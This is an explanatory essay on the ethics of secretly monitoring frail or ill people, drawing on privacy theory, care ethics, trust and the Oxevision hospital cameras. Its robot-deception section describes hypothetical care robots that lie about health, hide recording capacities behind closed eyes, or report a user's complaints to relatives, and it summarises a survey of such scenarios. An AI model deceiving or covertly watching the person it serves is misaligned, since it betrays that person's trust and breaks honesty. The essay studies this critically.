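Another account, closer to what the carer had in mind, is that secret watching is unfair. The father wants nobody to watch him in his bedroom, and his daughter wants to know whether he is falling. His wish alone may not outweigh hers, but he also expects privacy, and that expectation is supported by a long-standing convention that adults do not secretly watch one another in bedrooms and bathrooms. The daughter relies on the same convention whenever she shuts her own bathroom door, so it is unfair of her to exempt herself from it.

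*What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* (2011) also faults voyeurism for breaking conventions, as well as for deceit and harmful consequences, but rates it as only "something of a moral misdemeanor".

This account can protect the woman in the corridor, because the convention still applies when someone is no longer aware of it. Few people would think it acceptable to let strangers look at an undressed, unconscious patient just because he won't know. Benn opens his essay by distinguishing two senses of "private". A couple who retire to the bushes are in private only if nobody sees them, but a private room remains private even when an uninvited person walks in. A nursing home resident's bedroom is private in the second sense, whatever she believes about it.

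*The value of privacy for people with dementia* describes a similar case in Germany. In 2017, the daughter of a nursing home resident with dementia took a complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court to enforce her mother's fundamental rights, including the inviolability of her home. A newspaper summed up the dispute as whether carers may simply tear open the door. Her mother could have noticed such an open intrusion, but the claim was about whose room it was and who could enter.

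Conventions vary and change, which is a problem for an account that relies on them. A night nurse is allowed to look in on a sleeping patient, and a parent is allowed to watch a baby on a monitor. If hidden bed sensors became normal in care homes, residents might no longer be justified in expecting to sleep unmonitored, and the account would then provide no grounds for objecting to the sensors.

But people can only adjust their expectations to practices they know about, so a convention that permits monitoring has to develop from monitoring that isn't secret. A care home that tells every new resident about its bed sensors will change what residents expect. If it hides the sensors, residents' expectations stay the same, and the home violates them every night.

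The account also gives firmer answers about old technology than about new. There is a well-known rule against cameras in bathrooms, but no settled rule yet for radar that takes no picture or software that checks a person's small talk for signs of low mood.

### Calo's two kinds of privacy harm

Neither account shows that the father is worse off. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2010), the American legal scholar Ryan Calo argues that nearly all privacy harms are of two kinds. Subjective harm is the unwanted perception of being observed, with the anxiety, embarrassment or fear it brings. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against them, as in identity theft. Calo compares the two to assault and battery in American law, where assault is the apprehension of unwanted contact and battery is the contact itself.

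Subjective harm doesn't require a real observer, so a dummy camera can cause it. It can also begin after the observation has ended. In *De May v. Roberts* (1881), a woman gave birth in the presence of a man she took for the doctor's medical assistant. She later learned that he was an untrained acquaintance of the doctor, and the court allowed her to recover damages. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner accepts that such distress is a harm even when it seems to have no rational basis.

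Until she found out, though, she had suffered no privacy harm in Calo's sense, and neither has a father who never opens the clock. Calo accepts this and says that an undiscovered Peeping Tom commits a privacy violation without causing a privacy harm. He says people think the victim is harmed because they know about the watching and imagine how the victim would feel.

Calo tests the intuition by imagining an inventor whose telescope shows the private lives of beings on a distant planet. She can never affect them, and they can never find out about her. Her watching doesn't trouble him, although she sees everything a Peeping Tom would.

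The daughter's case differs importantly from the inventor's because she will have lunch with her father on Sunday. He will tell her he is sleeping well, and she will know that he cries at night. In an essay for the magazine *The Point*, Lowry Pressly asks what is bad for someone in a case of "foul and no harm", and suggests that the answer has to do with what a self is. Other people partly determine who we are, so most of us keep most of our thoughts to ourselves and behave differently at work and at home. A hidden camera takes away some of the father's control over how others see him, without his noticing. Whether this makes his life worse is debatable, but it does change something in his life, whereas the telescope changes nothing on the distant planet.

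Well-meant watching can also cause objective harm, even when nobody misuses the information in the ordinary sense. Calo says objective harm requires a use that is adverse to the person, and he gives doctors as an example of people who look at bodies to help. If the daughter sees her father stumble and has his blood pressure tablets checked, she is in the same position as the doctor. But if she shows the recording to her brother to persuade him that their father must move into a care home, she is using information against her father that he never expected anyone to have, even if she sincerely believes the move is good for him. Calo concedes that it isn't always easy to say what counts as adverse, and here it depends on whether the father's judgement or the daughter's is decisive. This is a realistic use of monitoring data, since safety worries in the ATTILA trial led to more moves into care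 among people with the full package of devices.

Calo points out that machines can combine personal information and make decisions that harm people without any human reading it. If software infers from the father's walking pattern that he is probably developing dementia, and a care agency's system then automatically moves him to a more restrictive plan, he has suffered a privacy harm even though nobody has watched the video.

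Calo's scheme awkwardly implies that the daughter causes no privacy harm if she never tells her father she is watching and uses what she learns only in ways he would welcome, but does cause harm if she tells him and he is upset. Calo meets the same problem with laws that require companies to notify customers of data breaches, since the letter may cause customers anxiety they would not otherwise have felt. He defends those laws anyway because they deter harm and give power to vulnerable people. The same case can be made for telling the father, who can ask for the camera to be taken out of the bedroom only if he knows it is there.

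### The paternalist's reply

A paternalist, who would interfere with someone's choices or deceive him for his own good, can say that this gives too much weight to one interest. The father also has an interest in not lying on the floor for nine hours with a broken hip. If a hidden camera gets him help sooner, he gains a great deal and loses only something he will never miss. The paternalist may add that Benn objects to falsifying a person's beliefs for reasons that are not that person's own, whereas the father himself wants to be found quickly after a fall.

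He probably does have that reason. But he may have others, such as wanting to undress unobserved, and his daughter has decided for him how to weigh them. Whether he shares a particular reason depends on how he would weigh it against the others, and she can usually learn that only by asking him.

Soft paternalism permits intervention when a choice is not informed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism permits overriding even a choice that is informed and voluntary.

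The standard example of soft paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill says that if there is no time to warn him, someone may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. Unlike someone watched in secret, the man knows he has been grabbed and can demand an explanation. Mill also allows force only because there is no time for a warning, and a daughter who runs a hidden camera for six months has had time to give one.

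Suppose the father refuses a bed sensor because he thinks it will send pictures to the neighbours. His refusal is uninformed, and the obvious remedy is to explain that it takes no pictures. If dementia prevents him from understanding this however she explains it, soft paternalism may justify fitting the sensor despite his refusal. Lahr and colleagues address this kind of situation when they discuss when sensors can be ethically justified without legally valid consent. But fitting the sensor without valid consent does not require hiding it, so hiding it needs a separate justification.

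Secrecy fits badly with soft paternalism. A soft paternalist intervenes because the person's choice rests on a mistake or ignorance. A hidden camera adds to the father's ignorance, so everything he does at home is a little less informed than before.

Hard paternalism goes further. Suppose the father understands exactly what the sensor does and says he would rather risk a long wait on the floor than have it in his bedroom. A hard paternalist may overrule him, but need not do so secretly. Seat belt laws override the choices of drivers who understand the risk, but those drivers know about the laws, can argue against them and can vote for someone who promises to repeal them. Similarly, if the father's daughter openly fits a sensor against his will, he can at least argue with her, complain to a social worker or sleep in another room.

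To justify secrecy as well as intervention, either kind of paternalist must also show that openness would defeat the purpose or do serious harm. This is a factual claim about a particular person, and it needs evidence. It may be true of someone who becomes terrified whenever his family mentions cameras. The prediction that someone would take the camera down is weaker evidence than it looks, because if he understands the camera, taking it down is how he refuses it.

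A consistent hard paternalist can accept that and still hide the camera, because they have already decided that safety outweighs the father's refusal. The remaining disagreement is about how much a competent adult's "no" should count. But secrecy matters even on the paternalist's terms, because it removes a way to catch mistakes. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues cite the argument that people are less likely to examine an influence critically when they don't know that anyone intends it. If the daughter thinks her father is wandering at night when he is only letting the cat in, he can't correct her unless he knows she has been watching.

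### Robots that hide what they can do

Secrecy takes a particular form when the machine watching a person also keeps them company. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher sorts robot deception into three kinds by what the robot's signal misrepresents.

- External state deception is about the world. A medical robot might give a patient a false impression of his health to tempt him into treatment he does not need.
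- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. Critics give robots that appear to cry or show concern as examples.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the robot really has. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording him.

Danaher thinks the first kind should be judged by the same standards as human conduct, so a lie that would be wrong for a nurse to tell would also be wrong for a robot. He argues that the second is usually not deception, because outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what another being feels, whether a robot or a spouse. Many people reject this claim, but the case against hidden cameras doesn't depend on it.

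The third kind worries him most. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a robot that closes its eyes to signal that it isn't watching but can still observe through cameras elsewhere on its body. People know what closed eyes mean, so the signal misleads them in a way that a plain box on the wall does not.

Danaher calls this betrayal, in the philosopher Avishai Margalit's sense. Margalit distinguishes thin relations, such as a shopper's with a shop, from thick ones, such as friendship and family. Thick relations rest on a shared history and a sense of belonging, and they carry duties of loyalty. Betraying someone means giving them good reason to reconsider what such a relation meant, and it typically involves a third party. Danaher argues that robots sold as companions and carers invite people into thick relations and so take on those duties.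 A robot owes these duties to the person who lives with it, and its manufacturer or owner can't cancel them by claiming that it is loyal to someone else.

Danaher's claim that a hidden capacity can amount to betrayal covers only thick relations and deception that undermines them. He is especially concerned with deception that goes against the user's interests. A companion robot that secretly counts the father's falls and calls an ambulance does not obviously work against him. If it also reports to his daughter whenever he complains about her, it is easier to see why he would feel betrayed. Danaher recommends asking whose motives the robot's signals serve. For a care robot, the answer could be the father, his daughter, the agency that pays for the robot or the company that stores the data, and quite possibly all of them.

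A bed sensor has no face and doesn't tell stories, so the father has no close relationship with it that secret monitoring could betray. He does have one with his daughter, but how secrecy affects their trust is a separate question from what the sensor does.

### What 498 people thought of robots that deceive

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested how people react to Danaher's three kinds of robot deception in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*. They recruited 507 people online, gave each person one of three short stories, and kept the answers of 498, whose average age was 37.

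In the first, a robot helps to look after Maria, a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home, because she can't remember that he died about three years ago. The robot tells her he will be home soon. In the second, Alex rents a holiday house in an area with a recent string of robberies. A robot housekeeper records video while it cleans, including when Alex is there, without Alex knowing. In the third, a robot that can't feel anything helps a shop worker carry a couch and says it will be really sore tomorrow. She tells it to stop and asks another colleague to help instead.

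Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and how deceptive the robot was from 0 to 100. They also said whether it was deceptive (yes, no or not sure) and explained in their own words how they would justify what it did.

| | Lie to Maria | Secret filming | Pretended soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval (−100 to +100) | +22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
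| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Offered one of the common justifications | 58% | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Said it could not be justified | 6% | 36% | 23% |

On average, people approved of the lie to Maria, although more than half called it deceptive. Their approval varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points. Of the 98 who gave one of the common justifications, 64 said the lie prevented harm and 34 said it spared her feelings. For the secret filming, 23 people mentioned robberies or safety, and 15 suggested the owner was checking the quality of the cleaning.

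Rosero and colleagues asked people how they would justify the robot's behaviour and counted how many gave a reason on a common theme. These figures don't show how many people thought the behaviour was justified, because someone can give the best available excuse for an act and still think it was wrong. Stine Johansen, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, nevertheless wrote in a summary for the public that 58% of respondents thought the first kind of lie was justified.

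Who participants blamed also depended on the story. After reading about the filming, only 20% said that the robot alone was deceptive, and 111 people named the owner or manager of the house. After reading about the lie to Maria, 79% said that the robot alone was deceptive. Most readers of the filming story therefore considered not just the robot but the person it seemed to be working for, as Danaher recommends.

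The study doesn't quite show that the public accepts kind lies to people with dementia and rejects secret filming, because each kind of deception appeared in only one story and the stories differed in many other ways. Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, while nothing suggests that Alex has any impairment. The robot lies to Maria for her sake, whereas the filming seems to serve the owner. A single comforting sentence is also a much smaller imposition than continuous recording. Any of these differences could explain much of the 97-point gap in approval.

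Reactions to a story also don't show how people would behave if their own father were on the floor, or how someone with dementia would feel about the camera. Unlike Alex, every reader knew about the filming. Calo would say their disapproval may partly reflect the discomfort they would feel in Alex's place, so it can't show that Alex was harmed before finding out.

How much the results matter depends on the moral theory. If secret watching is wrong because it breaks an expectation supported by convention, then what people expect helps determine whether it is wrong, and an average of −74.6 is good evidence that guests do not expect a cleaning robot to film them. If Benn is right, the filming would fail to respect Alex even if all 498 participants had approved of it.

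Rosero and colleagues did not test the case that matters most for families, in which a robot secretly films someone like Maria for her own safety. In their story, Maria's robot can monitor her mood and vital signs, but they don't specify whether she knows this, and they did not ask participants for their views on the monitoring.

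## Care ethics, trust and the effect of being found out

Benn's argument from respect would apply equally if a stranger had hidden the camera. But this daughter hid it because she loves her father, and what happens between them if he finds it matters to both. Care ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships like theirs, in which one person needs help and another gives it. It took shape in the 1980s in the work of Carol Gilligan, Nel Noddings and others, who drew largely on women's experience. Although its writers are wary of universal rules, they mostly give even a well-meaning daughter reasons to remove the camera.

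### Tronto's four phases of care

With Berenice Fisher, the political theorist Joan Tronto divided care into four phases. In *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, Tronto (2016) attaches a virtue to each.

1. Caring about means noticing that someone has a need, and its virtue is attentiveness. The daughter sees the bruises.
2. Caring for means accepting that one has to do something about the need. The virtue is responsibility. She decides that finding out about the falls is her job.
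3. Caregiving is the work itself, which takes competence. She has to pick a device that works and deal with its alerts at night.
4. Care-receiving is the other person's response to the care. The carer's virtue here is responsiveness: she finds out how the care went and what he needs next.

A hidden sensor can do very well at the first phase, since radar monitors the father at night more steadily than any relative could. Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues point out in *Moving beyond ‘safety’ versus ‘autonomy’* that sensors may also help care home staff respond to whichever resident needs them at that moment, which is part of caring well. The third phase depends on how often the alerts are right, and in the Tokyo care home fewer than half were.

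Secrecy hinders the fourth phase but doesn't block it entirely, since the sensor can show the daughter that her father has stopped falling. Tronto also accepts that care can be complete when the person receiving it says nothing, as with a baby or a patient in a coma, provided somebody checks that it has met the need. But she wants people who can comment on their care to do so, because their comments often reveal new needs. If the father doesn't know about the sensor, he can't say that it reassures him or that he would much rather have a rail beside the lavatory.

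### Noddings and care that the other person receives

Noddings asks for more than Tronto does. In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) describes a carer who first attends to what the other person is going through, then feels her energy shift towards his needs, and then responds. The other person completes the relation by showing in some way that he has received her care. If he doesn't, there is no caring relation, however hard she has tried.

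A person receiving care can contribute to the relationship without thanking the carer. A pupil can nod or ask another question, and a patient can sigh with relief, an example Noddings gives in *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*. Frail old people who can do little more than smile also contribute, and carers notice how much when the smiles stop.

Secret monitoring can't itself be care in Noddings's sense, because the father can't receive something he doesn't know about. If the sensor runs for six months and nothing comes of it, he has received no care. The help that follows from the monitoring can count as care, though, because Noddings allows responses that the person doesn't direct at the carer, such as a pupil's happy absorption in work that his teacher suggested. If the daughter learns from the sensor that her father trips on the hall rug, and she takes the rug away, he walks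 to the kitchen more easily and has received some care.

Open monitoring gives even someone without words something to respond to, if only by pulling off a wristband.

The philosopher Michael Slote treats care as a virtue of the carer, so on his view the daughter's concern and effort might be enough to make her conduct caring. Noddings (1999), in *Two Concepts of Caring*, replies that a carer can deserve full credit for her efforts while the relation still fails, sometimes through nobody's fault. Her example is schools where pupils complain that nobody cares, even though the teachers plainly do.

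In the later paper on teaching, she is more critical of what she calls virtue carers, who work conscientiously to meet needs they assume the other person has, rather than needs the person has expressed. Their pupils remember them for saying "Some day you'll thank me for this!" A daughter who never intends to tell her father about the camera can't appeal to his future gratitude, because she doesn't plan for him to know about it.

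Noddings does not forbid secrecy, however. She rejects absolute rules against lying and thinks a lie is sometimes more caring than the truth, depending on its effects on the particular person and on others around them. A daughter could use this to justify monitoring her father secretly if any mention of sensors terrified him. But she would have to know him well enough to predict the effects correctly, and Noddings thinks people are usually too quick to say they know how someone else feels.

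### Relational autonomy and epistemic injustice

Relational autonomy is the idea that people make decisions within relationships and institutions, which can help or hinder them. In *Ethical Tensions in the Use of Real-Time Location Systems in Dementia Care*, Liougas, Grigorovich and colleagues (2026) contrast it with the picture of a lone, rational chooser that they find in much medical ethics. The father's answer about a bed sensor may depend on who explains it to him and whether he believes his daughter will use the data to move him into a care home.

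A father's agreement to be monitored needs as much thought as his refusal. Ho (2020), in *Are we ready for artificial intelligence health monitoring in elder care?*, cites a study in which people who used a remote health monitoring system for longer came to feel more strongly that those important to them wanted them to use it. In another study that Ho cites, the adult children of people receiving Meals on Wheels liked home monitoring more than their parents did. A father who agrees to a sensor may partly be agreeing to stop his daughter worrying. That can be a good reason, but she should find out whether it is his only one.

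A family that decides things together has to include the father in the discussion, and a hidden camera leaves him out of it. This holds even for families who might say that asking for his individual consent imposes a foreign idea on them, and who may be right about how they live.

Epistemic injustice, a term coined by the philosopher Miranda Fricker, here means discounting what someone says because of who they are. Liougas and colleagues apply it to dementia care, where staff and relatives too often attribute a refusal of monitoring to the illness without considering that the person may mean it. AI can make this worse. Ho notes that people tend to think algorithms are more objective than humans, so an older person who rejects an algorithm's safety advice may face more scrutiny for it.

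The daughter can doubt her father's word without doing him an injustice. Romli and colleagues found that even people without dementia often fail to report falls they had written down. If she believes a good detector over his memory of last winter, she is following the evidence. She does him an injustice if she then stops believing him about the pain in his hip, which he can feel and the detector can't measure, or if she never asks him about the falls because she has decided that old men don't tell the truth about them.

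The problem is especially bad with hidden cameras. Suppose the father has mild dementia and tells his doctor that somebody is watching him at home. The doctor could easily mistake this for a delusion and might even prescribe medication for it. The daughter, who knows he is right, must either admit to the cameras or let the doctor record a true statement as a symptom.

### Whether care ethics excuses an overbearing carer

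The main objection to care ethics is that it suits people who are sure they know best. The daughter can say that she noticed a need, took responsibility and acted out of love, and she can quote Noddings on lying. Critics have also long complained that the theory is vague, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* lists ambiguity as a standard criticism. Vagueness helps whoever holds the power in a relationship, which here is the person with the camera.

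In *Creating Caring Institutions*, the care ethicist Tronto (2010) names paternalism as one of the two main risks of care, along with favouring those who are close to you. She observes that institutions tend to treat dependent people as incompetent and their suggestions as obstruction.

Tronto's remedy is to expect conflict and make room for it. She argues that no caring institution in a democratic society, including the family, can function well without a place where people can argue over what is needed. By this standard the hidden camera is a serious failure, because the father has no chance to object before it is used. Tronto also wants home care workers to meet in paid time to compare notes and to have some say in the rules they work under. A care home with bed sensors could hold similar meetings and include the residents, so that a woman who hates being checked every time she turns over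 can say so there.

Noddings replies that a carer should put her own values aside until she has heard what the other person is going through. When she can't give him what he asks for, she should refuse in a way that lets the conversation continue. A daughter who says "I'm sorry, I can't sleep unless there's a sensor in the hall" may be overbearing, but her father can answer her.

These replies show that an overbearing carer fails by care ethics' own standards. They are less helpful on who should apply those standards. Overbearing people generally believe they have listened, and the daughter would be judging her own conduct. Care ethics puts needs before rights, though Noddings doesn't reject rights. The father may well need a right he can invoke against someone who sincerely thinks she is meeting his needs. The theory is more useful for guiding the daughter than for protecting her father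 if she doesn't follow it.

### Baier's account of trust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. To trust someone is to depend on their good will, and so to be vulnerable if it runs out. Baier's first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will.

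The word "accepted" is a little misleading. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, explains that trust can begin without a deliberate choice and without the person having imagined any betrayal. The father has probably never wondered whether his daughter might film him, but he still trusts her not to.

He can't trust the sensor in this sense. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that many philosophers think people depend on chairs and the weather without trusting them. His trust is in the people who chose the sensor, run it and see its data.

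Baier analyses trust as having three parts, in that one person trusts another with some particular thing, and leaves them some discretion in looking after it. Someone can therefore betray a trust by taking on too much. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. This is untrustworthy, however kindly he meant it. Suppose the father gave his daughter a key so that she could get in if he was ill, and she uses it to install a camera while he is at the barber's. Like the babysitter, she has gone beyond what she was trusted to do, but with more at stake.

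Doing more than one was trusted to do isn't always wrong. Baier imagines a stranger who shoves her out of the way of falling masonry, and she says she would be grateful. A daughter who lets herself into her father's home because he hasn't answered the phone all day is like that stranger. Unlike the shove, which is brief and has an obvious reason, a camera hidden in the father's clock stays in place, and he has no way to see why it is there.

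### Whether the trust would survive his knowing

Baier points out that exploitation and conspiracy also thrive on trust, so some trust deserves to end. She proposes a test for whether a trusting relationship is decent. Each person relies on something in the other to keep the relationship going, and the relationship is morally bad to the extent that what they rely on would weaken if the other person knew about the reliance. Love, a shared concern and professional pride usually survive this knowledge, while ignorance, gullibility and fear usually don't.

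The daughter with the hidden camera relies on her father not looking inside the clock. The arrangement fails the test because he will look once he knows she is relying on that.

This kind of secrecy also tends to require more secrecy. She knows he was up at three but still has to ask how he slept. If she buys a night light because of what she saw, she has to invent another reason for buying it. Baier thinks something is rotten in a relationship where the trusted person depends on successfully covering up what she has done.

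If the father has agreed to a bed sensor, his daughter relies on his wish to stay in his own home and on his confidence that she will use the data as she promised. He can know that she relies on both and still continue with the arrangement. Baier accepts that some ignorance is proper in some kinds of trust, such as trust in national security officers, and the father could reasonably agree to a sensor without being told which nights his daughter checks it.

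Openness alone isn't enough to pass Baier's test. Suppose a daughter tells her father that he must accept a sensor or move into a care home. She has hidden nothing, but she is relying on his fear, and Baier expects a person with normal pride who realises this to look for ways round the threat. Ho suggests that users who feel overridden by a monitoring system may abandon it or find ways to trick it. The father could, for example, put a suitcase on the pressure mat.

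The test also applies to him. If he has been hiding his falls, he has been relying on his daughter not to notice, so their relationship was failing the test before she bought the camera. He hides the falls because he thinks she would move him to a care home, and that secrecy is why she spies on him. She could deal with this more directly by promising that a fall alone won't lead to a care home, and then keeping the promise when he tells her he has fallen.

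Baier acknowledges that the test has limits. It assumes that people mind being deceived, so a hidden camera might pass if the man being watched is so used to being managed that he wouldn't object. It covers only two people at a time and leaves out the network around them, which for a modern sensor includes a manufacturer and perhaps a care agency. Infants trust others but can't apply the test, and neither can a person with advanced dementia. Baier also thinks that trust may not survive an examination of what it rests on, and she advises against examining it unless there is already some distrust, as there is when a daughter is considering a hidden camera.

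### What happens when people feel controlled

Economists have tested whether control makes people less cooperative. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which students in Zurich played a game in pairs. One player, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to pass to the other, the principal, who started with none. The experimenters doubled every point passed. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

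A selfish agent would pass nothing if free and the minimum if controlled, so control should always pay. It often didn't.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average passed when left free | Average passed when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them, and most of those who reacted badly described the control as a sign of distrust. The highest minimum still benefited the principal on average because it made people who would have given little give more. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times. They again found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to seriously reduce the benefits of control.

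The experiment counts against monitoring that one side imposes, whether openly or in secret. It isn't evidence against hidden cameras in particular, because the principals in the game controlled their agents openly. If people resent a sign of distrust, the daughter has a reason to hide the camera well, though that reason holds only until her father finds it. Agreement seems to help, since Kessler and Leider (2012) found that a minimum often did not reduce effort when both sides had agreed to it.

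The game also differs greatly from a family. The players were strangers with money at stake, and agents lost every point they gave to the other player, whereas the father and daughter both want him to avoid injury. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* notes that researchers know little about how people respond to control when the two sides' financial interests coincide. The father might see a sensor as a sign of love, while a student would see a required minimum as an insult. Or the sensor might hurt him more than the minimum would hurt any student, because it comes from his daughter.

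### What people choose to tell

A study of teenagers is closer to the daughter's problem, because it examines how families find things out. Earlier researchers had found that teenagers whose parents knew a lot about their lives got into less trouble, and concluded that parents should keep a closer watch. In *Parental Monitoring*, the Swedish psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr (2000) pointed out that those studies had measured what parents knew, not how they learned it. They gave questionnaires to 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and to their parents, asking how much the teenagers volunteered, how much the parents asked, and how far the parents controlled them with rules, such as needing permission to go out.

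The parents knew mainly what their children chose to tell them. Staying out of trouble was also more closely linked to how much the children volunteered than to the parents' questions or rules. The pattern held in both the teenagers' and the parents' answers.

The result supports asking less than it seems to, since the parents' questions did not account for much of their knowledge either. When an AI system calls the father every morning with the same eight questions, his answers are more like a child's replies to a parent's questions than like a son mentioning at supper that he had a bad day. If the finding also applies to the father, the daughter should worry most about whether he feels able to bring up a fall himself.

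How far the study of teenagers applies to a man with memory loss depends a good deal on how much he can remember. A teenager who keeps quiet usually knows what he is withholding. A man with mild memory loss can still decide what to tell his daughter, and he has a stronger motive to conceal things than most teenagers because he could lose his home. A man with advanced dementia may be unable to remember last night, let alone tell her about it, however much he trusts her. The study also has other limits. None of the parents' rules involved a hidden camera, and because the data came from a single point in time, they can't establish whether talking keeps teenagers out of trouble or whether teenagers with nothing to hide talk more.

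### When the person finds out

None of these studies followed an older or ill person who discovered that someone had been secretly monitoring them. An experiment would be hard to justify because researchers would have to monitor ill people covertly and then let them find out. So the daughter has to estimate her father's reaction from weaker evidence.

Care workers can distrust monitoring even when it isn't secret. Hall and colleagues spent 175 hours observing three English dementia homes and interviewed 24 staff, nine relatives and three residents. Staff knew about the sensors, yet were prone to believe rumours that managers were using them to judge performance, even when this was untrue. The suspicion was understandable in one home, where the location system could also record where staff were through the pagers they carried. If people who know about a device become suspicious of its purpose,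 someone who finds a device that nobody mentioned will probably suspect worse. Liougas and colleagues warn that tracking may also undermine trust between staff and residents if staff turn their attention from care to surveillance, though they did not measure this effect.

The direction of the effect is easier to predict than its size. Students, care workers and teenagers differ from the father in most ways, but they can all withhold information. As long as he can too, finding the camera is unlikely to make him more forthcoming. With dementia, he could also forget that he found it, then find it again next month and be just as shocked.

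The chance of discovery also grows with time. A hypothetical 2% chance each month would become 38% over two years, and the daughter raises it each time she acts on something she could only have seen on the recording. If he then stops confiding in her, she may still have the camera and be able to see that he has fallen, but she won't learn from it that his hip has been hurting since Tuesday.

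## Documented harms of watching people for their own good

There is better evidence about people who could see a monitoring device but had little say over it. Much of it comes from psychiatric hospitals in England, where many NHS trusts (public bodies that run health services) have put a camera system called Oxevision in patients' bedrooms. Many of these patients are much younger than the father with the bruises, and some are in hospital against their will. But the staff watch for the same reason his daughter would, to find out quickly when someone alone in a bedroom is in danger.

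### What the camera records

*NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring* (Woodward, BBC News) describes a white box containing infrared sensors and a camera, near the ceiling in the corner of a bedroom. Software measures the patient's pulse and breathing and alerts staff when it detects signs of distress or unusual activity. Staff can also press a button at any time to watch 15 seconds of live video, according to Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026).

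The camera films around the clock. Its manufacturer, LIO Health (formerly Oxehealth), cites the 15-second limit as a privacy protection, but the limit applies only to what staff see at one time. When a barrister asked Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered "Possibly, yes", according to Hits Radio Essex's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

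An estimated 40% to 50% of England's mental health trusts use the system. Some trusts use it with older patients. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare Trust (2025), for example, included an older people's ward in a pilot that began in early 2024. Companies are also developing versions that use radar and show staff a stick figure or a dot, according to the *Brief guide* to these systems by the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England.

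A patient can see the box, but she can't tell by looking at it whether a nurse is watching her or whether anyone will keep the video.

### What patients knew and what they could refuse

The fullest evidence on what patients knew comes from the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of more than 2,000 people under the care of mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust admitted to the inquiry that its staff had assumed patients' "implicit consent" to the cameras, and that it should have done better at obtaining and recording consent.

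It is reasonable to infer consent when someone rolls up a sleeve for a blood test, because he knows what is about to happen and can pull his arm away. A patient sleeping in her assigned bedroom may not know what the monitoring box does, and she has nowhere else to sleep.

The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) describes how four other trusts handled consent. Some used the cameras mainly in seclusion rooms, where staff isolate patients they think may hurt someone.

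| Trust | Where it used the cameras | What patients could decide |
|---|---|---|
| North East London | Bedrooms, seclusion rooms and rooms for people the police bring in during a crisis | At first, staff told patients but did not need their consent. By October 2023, bedroom cameras were off by default and patients had to opt in. |
| Oxford Health | 25 of its 26 mental health wards | Ward cameras stay off until the patient agrees. Clinicians can override the wishes of someone who lacks capacity if they think the camera is in that person's best interests. |
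| East London | Seclusion rooms only | Staff do not always seek consent, and patients cannot opt out unless clinicians agree. |
| South London and Maudsley | One seclusion room and a unit for a single patient, both until 2022 | Staff did not seek consent. In the seclusion room, signs and talks informed patients, who could object. |

East London says it doesn't always ask because people in seclusion are often too distressed for a meaningful discussion, and trying to have one could delay safety checks or upset them more. This is plausible for the first hour, but it is a weaker reason for not explaining the camera the next morning, and it doesn't apply to someone reading quietly in an ordinary bedroom.

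In July 2025, almost two years after the trust in North East London made its cameras opt-in, an internal review found little evidence that patients' consent was informed, voluntary and free from coercion. Patients may well worry about how a refusal will look to the people who decide when they can go home. The review recommended removing the cameras from bedrooms and phasing them out elsewhere. The trust has since stopped using them on most wards but has kept them in seclusion rooms, where they are on by default.

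Some critics have called Oxevision covert even though its camera unit is in plain view. Pring (2021), in *‘Deep concern’ over high-tech system that allows ‘covert surveillance’ of service-users*, reported that staff on a women's ward in London could watch patients on video while they slept, without their consent. The description is understandable, since a sleeping patient doesn't know when a nurse has turned on the video. The CQC uses the word more narrowly, for surveillance designed to keep people unaware that it is or may be happening. By that definition, a camera that staff simply fail to explain is undisclosed rather than covert.

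Whether staff hid a camera or only failed to explain it matters more for judging the hospital than it does to the patient, who may know equally little in both cases. It also affects what the hospital can do about it, because staff can explain an unexplained camera right away, but explaining a hidden one defeats the purpose of hiding it.

### The complaint of Miss B

The patient known as Miss B entered a ward run by the Essex trust in October 2021. Staff at first kept her under one-to-one observation and later let her stay in her room alone. She told the BBC that there was no information about Oxevision on the ward, that nobody asked for her consent, and that staff contradicted one another about whether the system was recording her and how long it kept the video. She asked staff to turn it off in her room, and they refused.

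When she showered, staff came in to tell her how long she had been there. They said they were getting a lot of alerts and asked her to hurry up. She described a feeling of "constantly being watched, like never being alone, but also no-one's there". Her anxiety over the next five to six months was the worst it had ever been, and she believes Oxevision played a huge part in that.

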